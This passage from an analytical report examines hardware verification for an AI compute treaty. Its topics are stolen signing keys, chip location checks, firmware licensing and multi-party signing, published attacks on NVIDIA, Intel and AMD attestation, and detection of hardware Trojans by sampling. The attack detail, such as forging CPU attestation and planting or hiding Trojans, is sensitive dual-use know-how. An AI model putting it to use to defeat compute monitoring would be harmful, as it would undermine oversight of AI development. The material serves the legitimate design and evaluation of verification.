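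When a GPU starts, it ignores the Windows signature on the driver package and verifies the firmware inside with a different key from the stolen ones. The group also claimed to have firmware and internal documents, but nobody has publicly shown that it had the private key for GPU firmware. The theft shows that a leading chip maker can lose signing keys and that revoking them can be slow, but not that anyone can forge NVIDIA's firmware.

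| Stolen private key | What a thief could do | How to limit the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows code-signing key (2022) | Sign malware that Windows accepts | Block the certificates in Windows |
| Firmware signing key | Sign altered firmware that the chips will run | Disable the key on every chip |
| Key for reference files | Add altered firmware to the list of correct values | Revoke the certificate and sign the files again |
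| Key that certifies chips | Pass off an ordinary computer as an accelerator | Revoke it and certify the genuine chips again |
| Identity secret of one chip | Imitate that chip | Revoke that chip's certificate |

If the inspected state stole the firmware signing key, it could run its own firmware, but measured boot would still record an unknown hash. To avoid detection, the state would have to restart its chips with genuine firmware before each challenge or also steal the key that signs the reference files. Rollback protection wouldn't block this firmware, because the state could give it any version number before signing it.

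The victim of such a theft may never notice, since a copied key leaves the original in place. Even if NVIDIA noticed and could disable the key in fuses, someone would have to apply the change to 1,024 chips in the thief's building, and inspectors would need evidence of it from each chip. None of NVIDIA's 31 claims covers this change, though the fuse measurements in the full report might reflect it.

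### Location checks by law and by contract

US lawmakers already want chip makers to build a control function into exported accelerators. In May 2025 they introduced the Chip Security Act in response to legally exported chips ending up in China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would require chip makers to track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them.

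The drafts leave open how to do this. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips, and location checks through trusted servers with "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms". An amendment that the House Rules Committee published in August 2025 would require a location mechanism on each covered chip before export, starting within a year of the law's passage. The mechanism must use technology that is feasible on the day the law takes effect, which favors software and firmware changes over new chip designs.

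Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the server-based check. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with its signed identity. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur takes at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it look closer only by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer near the server.

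For a treaty, such a check would show that 1,024 genuine chips are near the declared site, which ordinary attestation can't do. It would not show what the chips are computing. It also needs landmark servers that both states trust, because the owner of a server controls its timing measurements.

The Chip Security Act had not become law as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 to send it to the full House, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defense bill, and the Trump administration had discussed the chip provisions with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised language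 and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Two days later, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately that they could of course meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

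People also disagree about whether the Act would lead to remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, claims that the Act forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). A maker could still add one voluntarily or under another law. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about alleged back doors for location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20.

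NVIDIA has meanwhile introduced location checks by contract. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud providers specializing in AI must use its Fleet Intelligence service so they can show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

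The agent program on the customer's servers is open source, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as read-only, meaning it collects data without controlling the GPU. It sends the data to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location from server data and communication delay, but according to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalty for customers who don't comply. The chips keep working if a customer deletes the agent, though the customer may lose NVIDIA's goodwill.

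### Chips that need a license to run

A firmware update could also add offline licensing, in which an accelerator runs only while it has a valid license, a short message signed by a licensing authority. The chip holds the authority's public key, checks the signature, and measures its own use or the elapsed time. When the license runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator loads a new one.

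Infobae reports that a bill Foster plans to introduce in 2027 would require a license to operate advanced processors, and that each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. The Chip Security Act could reveal a smuggled chip but would not disable it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds a rule that each license contains the lowest firmware version the authority accepts, and a chip with older firmware won't run. Owners can then no longer ignore updates. The chips don't need an internet connection, because anyone can deliver the licenses by any route, such as through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction.

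How long a license lasts determines how much a state could do after breaking with the treaty. If the authority stopped renewing 30-day licenses, the 1,024 accelerators could still perform at most

1,024 × 10¹⁵ × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.65 × 10²⁴ operations

before they stopped, about a quarter of the forbidden run. With 90-day licenses they could perform 7.96 × 10²⁴, still below the limit. Ten sites of this size that worked together would pass 10²⁵ in a little over 11 days, though, so the treaty would need either much shorter licenses or limits on how many sites can cooperate. Short licenses mean more work for the operator and more opportunities for an outage at the authority to stop honest work.

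The chip also needs a clock its owner can't manipulate. If it counts only its hours of use, the owner can save up unused licensed time. A state that left its chips idle through four monthly licenses would have 120 days of running time saved, more than the 113 days a forbidden run takes at full speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring usage reports to prevent this.

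Licenses give the issuer power over a rival's computers, which few states would accept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes that a license from any one of several major states should be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. This rule doesn't work between only two states, because the inspected state would license its own chips. If both had to sign every license, each could switch off the other's data centers. The any-one rule works better for missing chips, since the owner can show good faith by asking all the issuers to refuse licenses for them.

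### Ways to limit the signer

If chips only have to report and not enforce anything, the verifying state can protect itself without the signing key by keeping its own list of acceptable firmware and treating everything else as unapproved. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise considers voluntary updates sufficient for attestation, because the report shows which version is in use. The two states could still disagree about what belongs on the list, but the maker couldn't settle the dispute by releasing new firmware.

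The strictest such list allows only one version of the firmware, identified in the treaty by its hash. The treaty's experts then have years to study that version. Freezing the firmware prevents anyone from adding a back door later, but it also prevents repairs, and the inspected state has a strong reason to look for flaws and keep them secret. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a freeze would also tie the inspected state to one driver, since the GSP's firmware comes with the driver. New models often need newer software, so pressure to end the freeze would grow every year.

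A public log would let updates continue while exposing secret ones. The maker would add the hash of every version it signs to a list that anyone can copy and nobody can shorten or rewrite unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch wrongly issued website certificates. Inspectors would reject any chip whose measurement isn't in the log, so a special version for one customer would either appear there or fail inspection. Without a log, the maker would have to prove that it never signed a certain version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key.

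A log entry doesn't reveal what the firmware does. To check that, outsiders need the source code and a reproducible build, in which the same source always compiles to the same file. Caliptra is well placed for this because its code is public and, according to Bryankel, each release has a version label. For GSP-RM, NVIDIA would need to open the source, or at least let experts from both states compile it in a room that NVIDIA controls. Even then, comparing hashes wouldn't reveal a subtle bug planted in the source.

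The treaty could also transfer approval to the verifier. In Caliptra, inspectors could have the fuses hold a hash of the verifying state's key instead of the owner's. The chip would then run only Caliptra firmware signed by both the maker and the verifying state. If the maker is a company in the inspected state, neither side can change the firmware alone. If the maker is in the verifying state, that side controls both signatures, and the inspected state loses the protection it had as owner. Because fuses are permanent, the arrangement would outlast the treaty.

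### Two signatures or three

With joint signing, the chip itself enforces the division of power over its firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a procedure in which the chip stores the public keys of n approved signers and a threshold k. The chip hashes the new firmware, checks the attached signatures while skipping unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures. The keys would have to be in place from the start, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding them when the security device is assembled.

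If k of n states must sign the firmware, a back door needs k states to agree on it, while n − k + 1 states can block a patch. For a fixed group of signers, each increase of one in k therefore raises the number of states needed to approve a back door by one and lowers the number needed to block a patch by one.

| Rule | States that must agree to approve a back door | States needed to block a patch |
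| --- | --- | --- |
| One of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All of three | 3 | 1 |

Suppose states A and B must both sign each firmware update. Neither can secretly add a back door if both can read the source code and rebuild the firmware from it. If A's company supplies closed-source firmware, B's signature gives little assurance. A thief would need both keys to sign an update, but if either state lost its key, the chips could never be updated again. Either state can also block a patch by refusing to sign it. For example, A might find a flaw in version 7 that lets it hide a training run, exploit the flaw on its own chips, and keep raising technical objections to B's fix.

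If a third state, C, is added and any two of the three can sign firmware, B and C can sign the repair without A. But A and C can also sign a version with a hidden exception for A's training runs. Once A installs it, its chips send reports that count as approved under the treaty. B could examine the new version and protest, but could not veto it. The United States and China would have difficulty finding a third state that neither regards as the other's ally. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests letting a bloc of smaller states act as a single signer, which might help.

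The number of signatures required can vary with the type of change. Changing a number within an agreed range, such as the compute limit, could need fewer signatures than new firmware, because the chip can check the range itself. Security patches are poor candidates for a lower threshold, because a chip can't tell a patch from a back door. Changing the list of signers should need every signer's signature. Under a two-out-of-three rule, A and C could use one update to remove B's key and then decide everything else between themselves.

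For updates that impose binding rules, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that every signer must approve a new version and that each version expires after a period such as three months. A smaller group, such as a majority, could extend a version that is about to expire, so that a single state couldn't disable all the chips by refusing to approve a new one.

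Under this rule, if there are three states, B and C refuse to extend the flawed version 7, and A can't extend it alone. A then has to sign the repair within three months, or its own chips stop along with everyone else's. The rule doesn't solve the problem with two states. A majority of two states means both of them, so either state can stop all the chips by refusing an extension. If one signature were enough, A could extend the flawed version forever.

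Expiry also depends on A's chips still enforcing it. If the flaw in version 7 also lets A bypass the expiry check, B's and C's chips will stop at the deadline while A's keep running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives this kind of one-sided failure as a possible reason for states to reject binding rules on chips altogether. Under an agreement that only verifies compliance, B could at least respond immediately, because it would still control its own chips.

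## How have these security blocks stood up to attack?

A treaty can divide the power to sign firmware among several states, but the chip then has to enforce that division against its own owner. Chip makers designed for a different situation, in which one party owns the data and another operates the server. They are fairly open about the attacks they don't try to stop.

### What NVIDIA promises

NVIDIA assumes that the attacker controls the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential-computing mode should withstand software attacks, rollback to older software, attacks on the cryptography, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks". These physical attacks use a device to listen in on a connection, such as the PCIe link between CPU and GPU or the link to the server's DDR memory. The GPU encrypts its traffic with the CPU and switches off JTAG, a standard debugging port. The server's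 management controller gets only general information about the card's health. Sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service are out of scope.

Gu and colleagues are more specific. They assume an attacker who may unplug GPUs but doesn't open the chip's package to reach the connections and memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk would discourage an intruder who has access to one GPU for one night. But an inspected state could ruin 50 of its 1,024 accelerators practicing the attack and report them as broken, unless the treaty obliges it to hand over broken chips.

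The exclusion of denial of service also matters more under a treaty, because a state can deny service to inspectors by unplugging a GPU before a challenge, and no security block can prevent that.

### Experiments on a working H100

Gu and colleagues tested the software side of this promise. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and examined the GPU from the position of a hostile server, then repeated the work with a second virtual machine and a newer driver.

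Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers and found only 1,042 positions that were still readable in confidential-computing mode. In normal mode, 80.25% of the reads returned an error, whereas in confidential-computing mode 99.78% returned zero. Hidden registers and empty positions both return zero, so an attacker learns little from those reads. NVIDIA doesn't document what the 1,042 readable positions do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they have to stay open. The scan only read registers, so it doesn't show whether a server could change any of them.

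The messages between the CPU and the GPU were less well protected. The driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their messages, but much of the data around the contents remained readable, including the queue positions that determine which message comes next. Gu and colleagues examined six paths:

| Path | What a hostile server could learn | Whether it could interfere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | When commands run, and sometimes which type | It might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
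| Memory transfers through the GSP | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing | No sign of it |
| Reports of memory errors | That an error occurred | No sign of it |
| Memory shared by CPU and GPU | The state of one command queue | Perhaps, but signatures should expose altered commands |
| Wiping of GPU memory | The wipe commands | It could alter the signal that a wipe has finished |
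| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

None of these findings lets anyone forge an attestation report or obtain the key that signs it. They are also less useful to an inspected state than to a dishonest cloud company, because the state runs the virtual machine itself and can already see everything in it. They would matter if the verifying state put its own secrets on the GPU, as in OpenMined's joint tests, or if a treaty relied on commands to the GSP, for instance to log each job. A server that can drop or repeat commands could falsify such a log, so the GSP would have to number its own entries.

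Gu and colleagues tested only a single GPU, and sent their findings to NVIDIA. On newer hardware, the connections between GPUs add a gap in attestation itself. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes Blackwell B300 servers whose operator divides eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. A customer can verify the CPU's report and the GPU's mode, but the evidence doesn't yet cover the program that manages the connections, its settings or the routes it sets up. A treaty that limited groups of chips would need evidence about all three.

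The CPU may be the weakest part of the arrangement, because anyone who breaks into the confidential virtual machine it runs also controls the GPU assigned to that machine. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's technology for such machines and four in Intel's. Makers can fix many of these flaws with updates, but not those exploited by a group of attacks published in 2025.

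### Physical attacks on the CPU

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail are attacks that use a small device on the connection between a server's CPU and its memory, which requires physical access to the machine. WireTap and Battering RAM work only on the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists third-generation Xeon processors as affected by the two older attacks, and fourth-generation, fifth-generation and Xeon 6 processors as affected by TEE.fail. These include the CPUs that customers combine with NVIDIA's GPUs for confidential computing.

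In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe extracting the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine, from machines that Intel classed as fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, the researchers could sign a report about any virtual machine, including one with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they extracted a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature against earlier attacks of this type.

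The equipment for the attack cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. Chuang and colleagues judge that a hobbyist could carry out the attack.

Chuang and colleagues got around NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own, then ran programs without any protection while the checks passed. This worked because only the CPU's report tied the GPU to a particular server, and they could forge the CPU's report. Nertney and Gilson's unsolved problem of binding components together is therefore a practical weakness.

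Neither CPU maker plans to stop these attacks on current products. Intel says the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the CPU's memory encryption with an update. The researchers attribute the weakness to a design choice. To raise encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, Intel gave up protections that its earlier chips for personal computers had.

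One of NVIDIA's goals for confidential computing is to prevent a device on the DDR memory connection from leaking data, but Intel or AMD protects the data there, and neither company promises to prevent such leaks.

Operators of some affected services have responded by checking where a server is, or by accepting only specific CPUs that they know are in a secure building. Location checks can show that a server is in the declared data center, but that doesn't help a verifying state much because the building belongs to the suspected attacker.

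### Attacks on accelerators and their boot code

Research on attacking GPUs directly advanced quickly in 2026, though mostly on cheaper products. Several groups used Rowhammer, a weakness in which heavy use of some memory cells changes the contents of neighboring ones. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. The GeForge researchers took full control of a computer through its RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card.

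Error-correcting memory, which repairs small errors automatically, stopped some of the earlier attacks, but a later one, GPUThor, got past it. OSG (2026), a US consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, warned its members in August that researchers had used GPUThor to change memory on four of NVIDIA's RTX A-series workstation cards. An attacker could use this to crash the GPU or take over the server. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with strict limits on the GPU's access to the server's memory, and using data-center products where security matters more.

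All four workstation cards use GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 uses HBM, so the results don't show that an H100 is vulnerable. An inspected state also wouldn't need an attack to take over its own server. The concern is that such an attack could alter firmware in the GPU's memory after start-up. The measurement would still describe the original version, and NVIDIA's protection of loaded firmware may not have been designed for memory that changes without a write command.

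Flaws in secure boot and related code have also appeared on several NVIDIA products:

- **Tegra X1:** In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of this chip, which Nintendo used in its Switch console. Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the millions it had already sold.
- **Jetson and IGX Orin:** heise online's *AI platforms* reports a flaw in the start-up firmware of these computers for robots and industrial machines. An attacker needs physical access, and NVIDIA has released updates.
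- **DGX Spark:** BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* describes a flaw in this desktop AI computer with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It could give someone who already has high privileges access to protected areas of the chip. The UAE Cyber Security Council lists three less severe flaws in the same component, SROOT. One update fixes them all.

Two of these three needed only an update, but the Tegra flaw was in read-only memory, like the flaw in Caliptra 2.1. None of these results breaks the secure boot of an H100 or a Blackwell data-center GPU. That is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers can obtain these GPUs and nobody outside NVIDIA can read their boot code.

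### Reasons for doubt and signs of progress

Baker and colleagues think that security features in the chip could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any verification method. They doubt today's versions because of untrusted suppliers, the lack of vetted, open designs, and the lack of a settled way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. The owner of an insecure chip may also have to replace it, whereas a separate monitoring device could be added to existing chips and designed mainly for security. They expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems, and they recommend paying people to attack the proposals.

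The physical attacks of 2025 support this view, but other evidence, most clearly from phones, suggests that sustained effort can make hardware much harder to break. In 2019 a researcher published a boot ROM flaw that affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X and that Apple couldn't repair, but later chips didn't have it. In 2024, leaked documents from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces, showed that it couldn't yet open locked iPhones with the newest software. In 2025 Apple doubled its top reward for a complete attack to $2 million.

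A phone's owner usually wants the security to work, though, and installs the updates. Game consoles are closer to the treaty case because some owners want to run copied games. Microsoft designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, to resist attacks by owners with physical access. Its secure boot went at least ten years without a publicly known break. This shows that a company can protect a device from its owners for a long time, but those owners didn't have a state's laboratories and had much less to gain from copied games than a state would from a military advantage.

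NVIDIA also uses formal verification, in which software tools prove mathematically that a program has certain properties for every possible input, not just the inputs tried in ordinary testing. Since about 2018 the company has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a programming language made for such proofs. The proofs can rule out common causes of security flaws, such as a program writing beyond the memory reserved for it.

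Nertney and Mandakolathur say a root of trust is founded on formal verification and code that nobody can change. They don't say which code NVIDIA has verified. The proofs hold only if the hardware carries out each instruction correctly, so they don't cover an attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply to make it skip a check. They also don't cover a key that leaks through the chip's electrical behavior. A verifying state would have to accept the proofs without checking them or persuade NVIDIA to show the code to the state's experts.

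### What one stolen key would buy

An inspected state has little reason to steal a key today, because the reports don't describe a GPU's work and a GPU that trains a forbidden model still passes. A key becomes useful once the reports describe that work, as Baker and colleagues' workload certificates would. Anyone with the signing key could then certify a month of harmless inference on a GPU that had spent the month on forbidden training, and every signature would be valid.

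How many servers a single key can sign for depends on the verifier's records. The 1,024 accelerators fill 128 servers of eight GPUs each. If the treaty relies on certificates signed by the CPU, and the verifying state accepts any signature from a genuine Intel CPU, the inspected state needs to attack only one server, because that server's key can sign for all the others. If inspectors open ten servers at random, the chance that they pick the attacked one is 10/128, or about 8%.

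Now suppose the inspectors record the identity of every CPU at the start and accept each server's certificates only from its own CPU. The state now needs a separate key for every server whose work it wants to disguise. A forbidden run that takes a year needs about 317 GPUs, and so 40 servers. The chance that none of those 40 is among the ten is

(88/128) × (87/127) × … × (79/119) ≈ 0.02

so the inspectors find at least one with a probability of 98%. Keeping a list of 128 CPUs costs almost nothing and makes the same inspection about twelve times as likely to succeed.

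The calculation assumes that opening a server leaves a trace. After copying the key, an attacker could remove the device, and the server would work as before. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the memory slots when they record the CPUs, before the state has had time alone with the servers. Sealing the slots is easier than building a chip that no laboratory can open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same case for treaty hardware in general, using the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. But seals don't help if a flaw lets someone copy keys over the network.

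If a GPU's permanent device identity key leaked, NVIDIA could revoke its certificate but couldn't give the chip a new key. The loss would affect only that GPU, unless the attacker had found a method that works remotely on all GPUs.

Checks that don't use the key limit the damage further. An electricity meter outside the server gives the same reading whoever holds the key, and re-running a sample of the declared work can expose an invented record. If three independent checks each missed a cheat 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. If one key signs the workload certificates, the count of certificates and the CPU's measurement of the software, these are not independent, and a treaty should count them as one check.

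The other checks also have weaknesses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognized AI training from power use, network traffic and similar data with 95% accuracy. Nobody had systematically tested them against an operator who disguised the work, and no published study gave the rate of false alarms for detection from power use alone. The state would have more trouble hiding the people involved. To take keys from 40 servers, it would need technicians to open them and colleagues not to report it, and any of them could later talk to an inspector.

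## Can a state trust security hardware made in a rival country?

Stealing keys from 40 servers takes technicians, equipment and luck. The company that made the chips needs none of these because it can create a new key and certify that it belongs to a genuine accelerator. A valid signature therefore gives little assurance to a state that expects the maker to cheat on its government's behalf.

China would have this problem if it inspected an American data center full of NVIDIA GPUs, and so would the United States if it inspected a Chinese cluster of Ascend chips. If the Chinese cluster contains NVIDIA GPUs instead, the United States can trust the reports more, but China has its rival's security processors in its own data centers.

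### Backdoors, forged reports and planted flaws

A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone use or control a chip without its owner's knowledge. A state that buys foreign accelerators may fear that the maker's government could use a backdoor to copy data from them or switch them off in a crisis. The owner can block most remote commands and leaks by disconnecting the data center from the internet. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that altered chips could all start an attack without anyone triggering it.

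The verifying state worries about forged reports. The maker needs only a false certificate to produce them. Every real chip in the building could be flawless, so opening the chips would not expose the fraud.

A planted flaw is a deliberate weakness, such as a random number generator whose output someone can predict, or a signature check that accepts one particular false signature. If the weakness is in the circuits, engineers call it a hardware Trojan. A flaw planted by the designer is in every chip of that model, but a factory or someone on the shipping route could alter only some of the chips. Both rivals may even use the same factory. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of advanced chip production at over 90% in 2023, and mentions allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through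 front companies.

### The H20 dispute

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 Washington began to require a license for it anyway, and NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. In mid-July, after the US government promised to lift the restriction, the company said it would resume sales. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to submit documents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, Chinese law doesn't normally treat such a summons as a penalty.

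According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the Chinese regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips have "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports a stronger version, in which the regulator claimed that these technologies were built into the H20. CTV News reported that NVIDIA told the Associated Press its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

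Neither statement came with technical evidence. The regulator's statement, as quoted, contains no test results, code or explanation of how a shutdown command would reach the chip. If anything, the lawmakers' demand for tracking suggests that the exported chips lacked it. CSIS cites an estimate that location checks would take a firmware update costing under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. So NVIDIA could add tracking cheaply, but that doesn't mean the H20 has it. The H20 can sign attestation reports that identify the chip, but only if software on the owner's server forwards the request.

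Outsiders can't check NVIDIA's denial either, because the GPU's security firmware is closed. The denial also covers only the present, since a later signed update could change what the chip does.

The dispute then became part of a wider quarrel over chip sales. In December 2025 President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell China the more powerful H200. In January 2026 Beijing limited imports to "necessary" and "special" circumstances, such as university research, although Chinese firms had ordered about two million of the chips. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), observers guessed at several motives, including support for Chinese chip makers, bargaining with Washington and security.

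Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In November, however, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that NVIDIA was selling only small numbers of H200s, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases. The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25% tariff. There is no public sign that anyone tampers with them there, but a regulator worried about tampering in transit would have strong reason to object to this route.

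None of this reporting mentions a technical finding by the Chinese regulator. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026. The purchase suggests that some buyers with secrets to protect find the risk tolerable.

### Comparing a chip with its design

To settle such an accusation, experts would need the chip's design and a way to confirm that the chip matches it. Baker and colleagues outline the procedure:

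1. The maker discloses the circuit description (RTL) and the layout, which is the geometric plan that the factory follows.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random, remove their layers one by one and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope.
3. They compare the photographs with the layout.
4. They check that the layout implements the RTL, either by reconstructing the circuit from it or by running the design software again.
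5. They search the RTL for backdoors.

Stopping after step 3 would show only that the factory built what the designer asked for, including any backdoor. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the common shortcut of comparing the photographs with those of a chip known to be good. This does not work if the designer planted the flaw, because there is then no good chip to compare with.

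Experts disagree about how thoroughly a modern accelerator can be inspected. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that nobody knows how to image a chip with tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. They doubt that even destructive imaging would recover the whole design. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest saving time by working in parallel, for example by grinding each of many chips down to a different layer and photographing all the layers at once.

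That saves time but uses up chips. If a chip has 100 layers and inspectors see only one layer of each chip, they need 30,000 chips to see every layer 300 times. At $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone would cost $900 million.

Inspectors could limit the work to the security block, which is tiny in a design like Caliptra. But they would have to trace its connections into the rest of the chip to confirm that the block they photographed controls the chip and isn't a decoy. They would also have to read its read-only memory, because malicious start-up code can report a false measurement of itself. Rerunning the design software instead of reconstructing the circuit would be difficult. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

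Shrinking transistors make step 3 harder too. Designers assemble circuits from a factory's library of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do one simple job. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) compares cells by their vias, the vertical connections between layers, in microscope images. The method detected tiny differences at 90, 40 and 28 nanometers, but every library except the 65-nanometer one also contained different cells with identical via patterns. An attacker could swap one such cell for another without changing the pattern that inspectors compare. Cells were harder to tell apart at 28 nanometers than at 40, and the researchers expect the trend to continue, although they had only one 28-nanometer design. The leading accelerators a treaty would cover use processes of about 5 nanometers or less, several generations newer than those in the demonstrations.

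Some Trojans barely change the layout. An attacker can alter a transistor's dopants, the impurities that determine how it conducts, without changing the wiring. *Two Countermeasures* describes Trojans of this kind that change 4 of the 32 transistors in each of a few memory cells.

Methods that leave the chip intact miss small changes as well. Inspectors can measure a chip's power use or other side effects, but this typically misses Trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the whole design. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, a ten-thousandth is five million transistors. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* tests another method, which maps the magnetic fields of a working chip with a diamond sensor. The tests used programmable chips as stand-ins for altered ones and excluded dopant changes.

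### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that 1% of a large fleet is altered and that inspectors always recognize an altered chip. The chance that 300 random samples include at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For 100,000 accelerators, 300 is a tolerable loss of 0.3%, worth about $9 million. For the example cluster of 1,024 it would be 29% of the chips, so a treaty should draw its sample from a state's whole fleet.

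If inspectors recognize an altered chip only with probability r, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − 0.01 × r)³⁰⁰

| Chance of recognizing an altered chip | Chance that 300 samples expose one | Samples needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

The table overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that each altered chip gives inspectors an independent chance to find the alteration. Usually, an inspection method either can detect a given kind of alteration or can't. If there is a 50% chance that the attacker chose a Trojan that microscopes can't detect, inspecting 300 chips has about a 48% chance of exposing the cheating, and destructively inspecting the entire fleet would raise this only to 50%.

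False alarms do as much damage as missed alterations. Suppose inspectors recognize every altered chip but also wrongly flag 1% of good ones, perhaps because of dust or uneven grinding. In a sample of 300 chips, they would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one if none in the fleet were altered, and a 99.8% chance if 1% were. A single flagged chip is therefore almost no evidence of cheating, and the treaty needs a second test for flagged chips.

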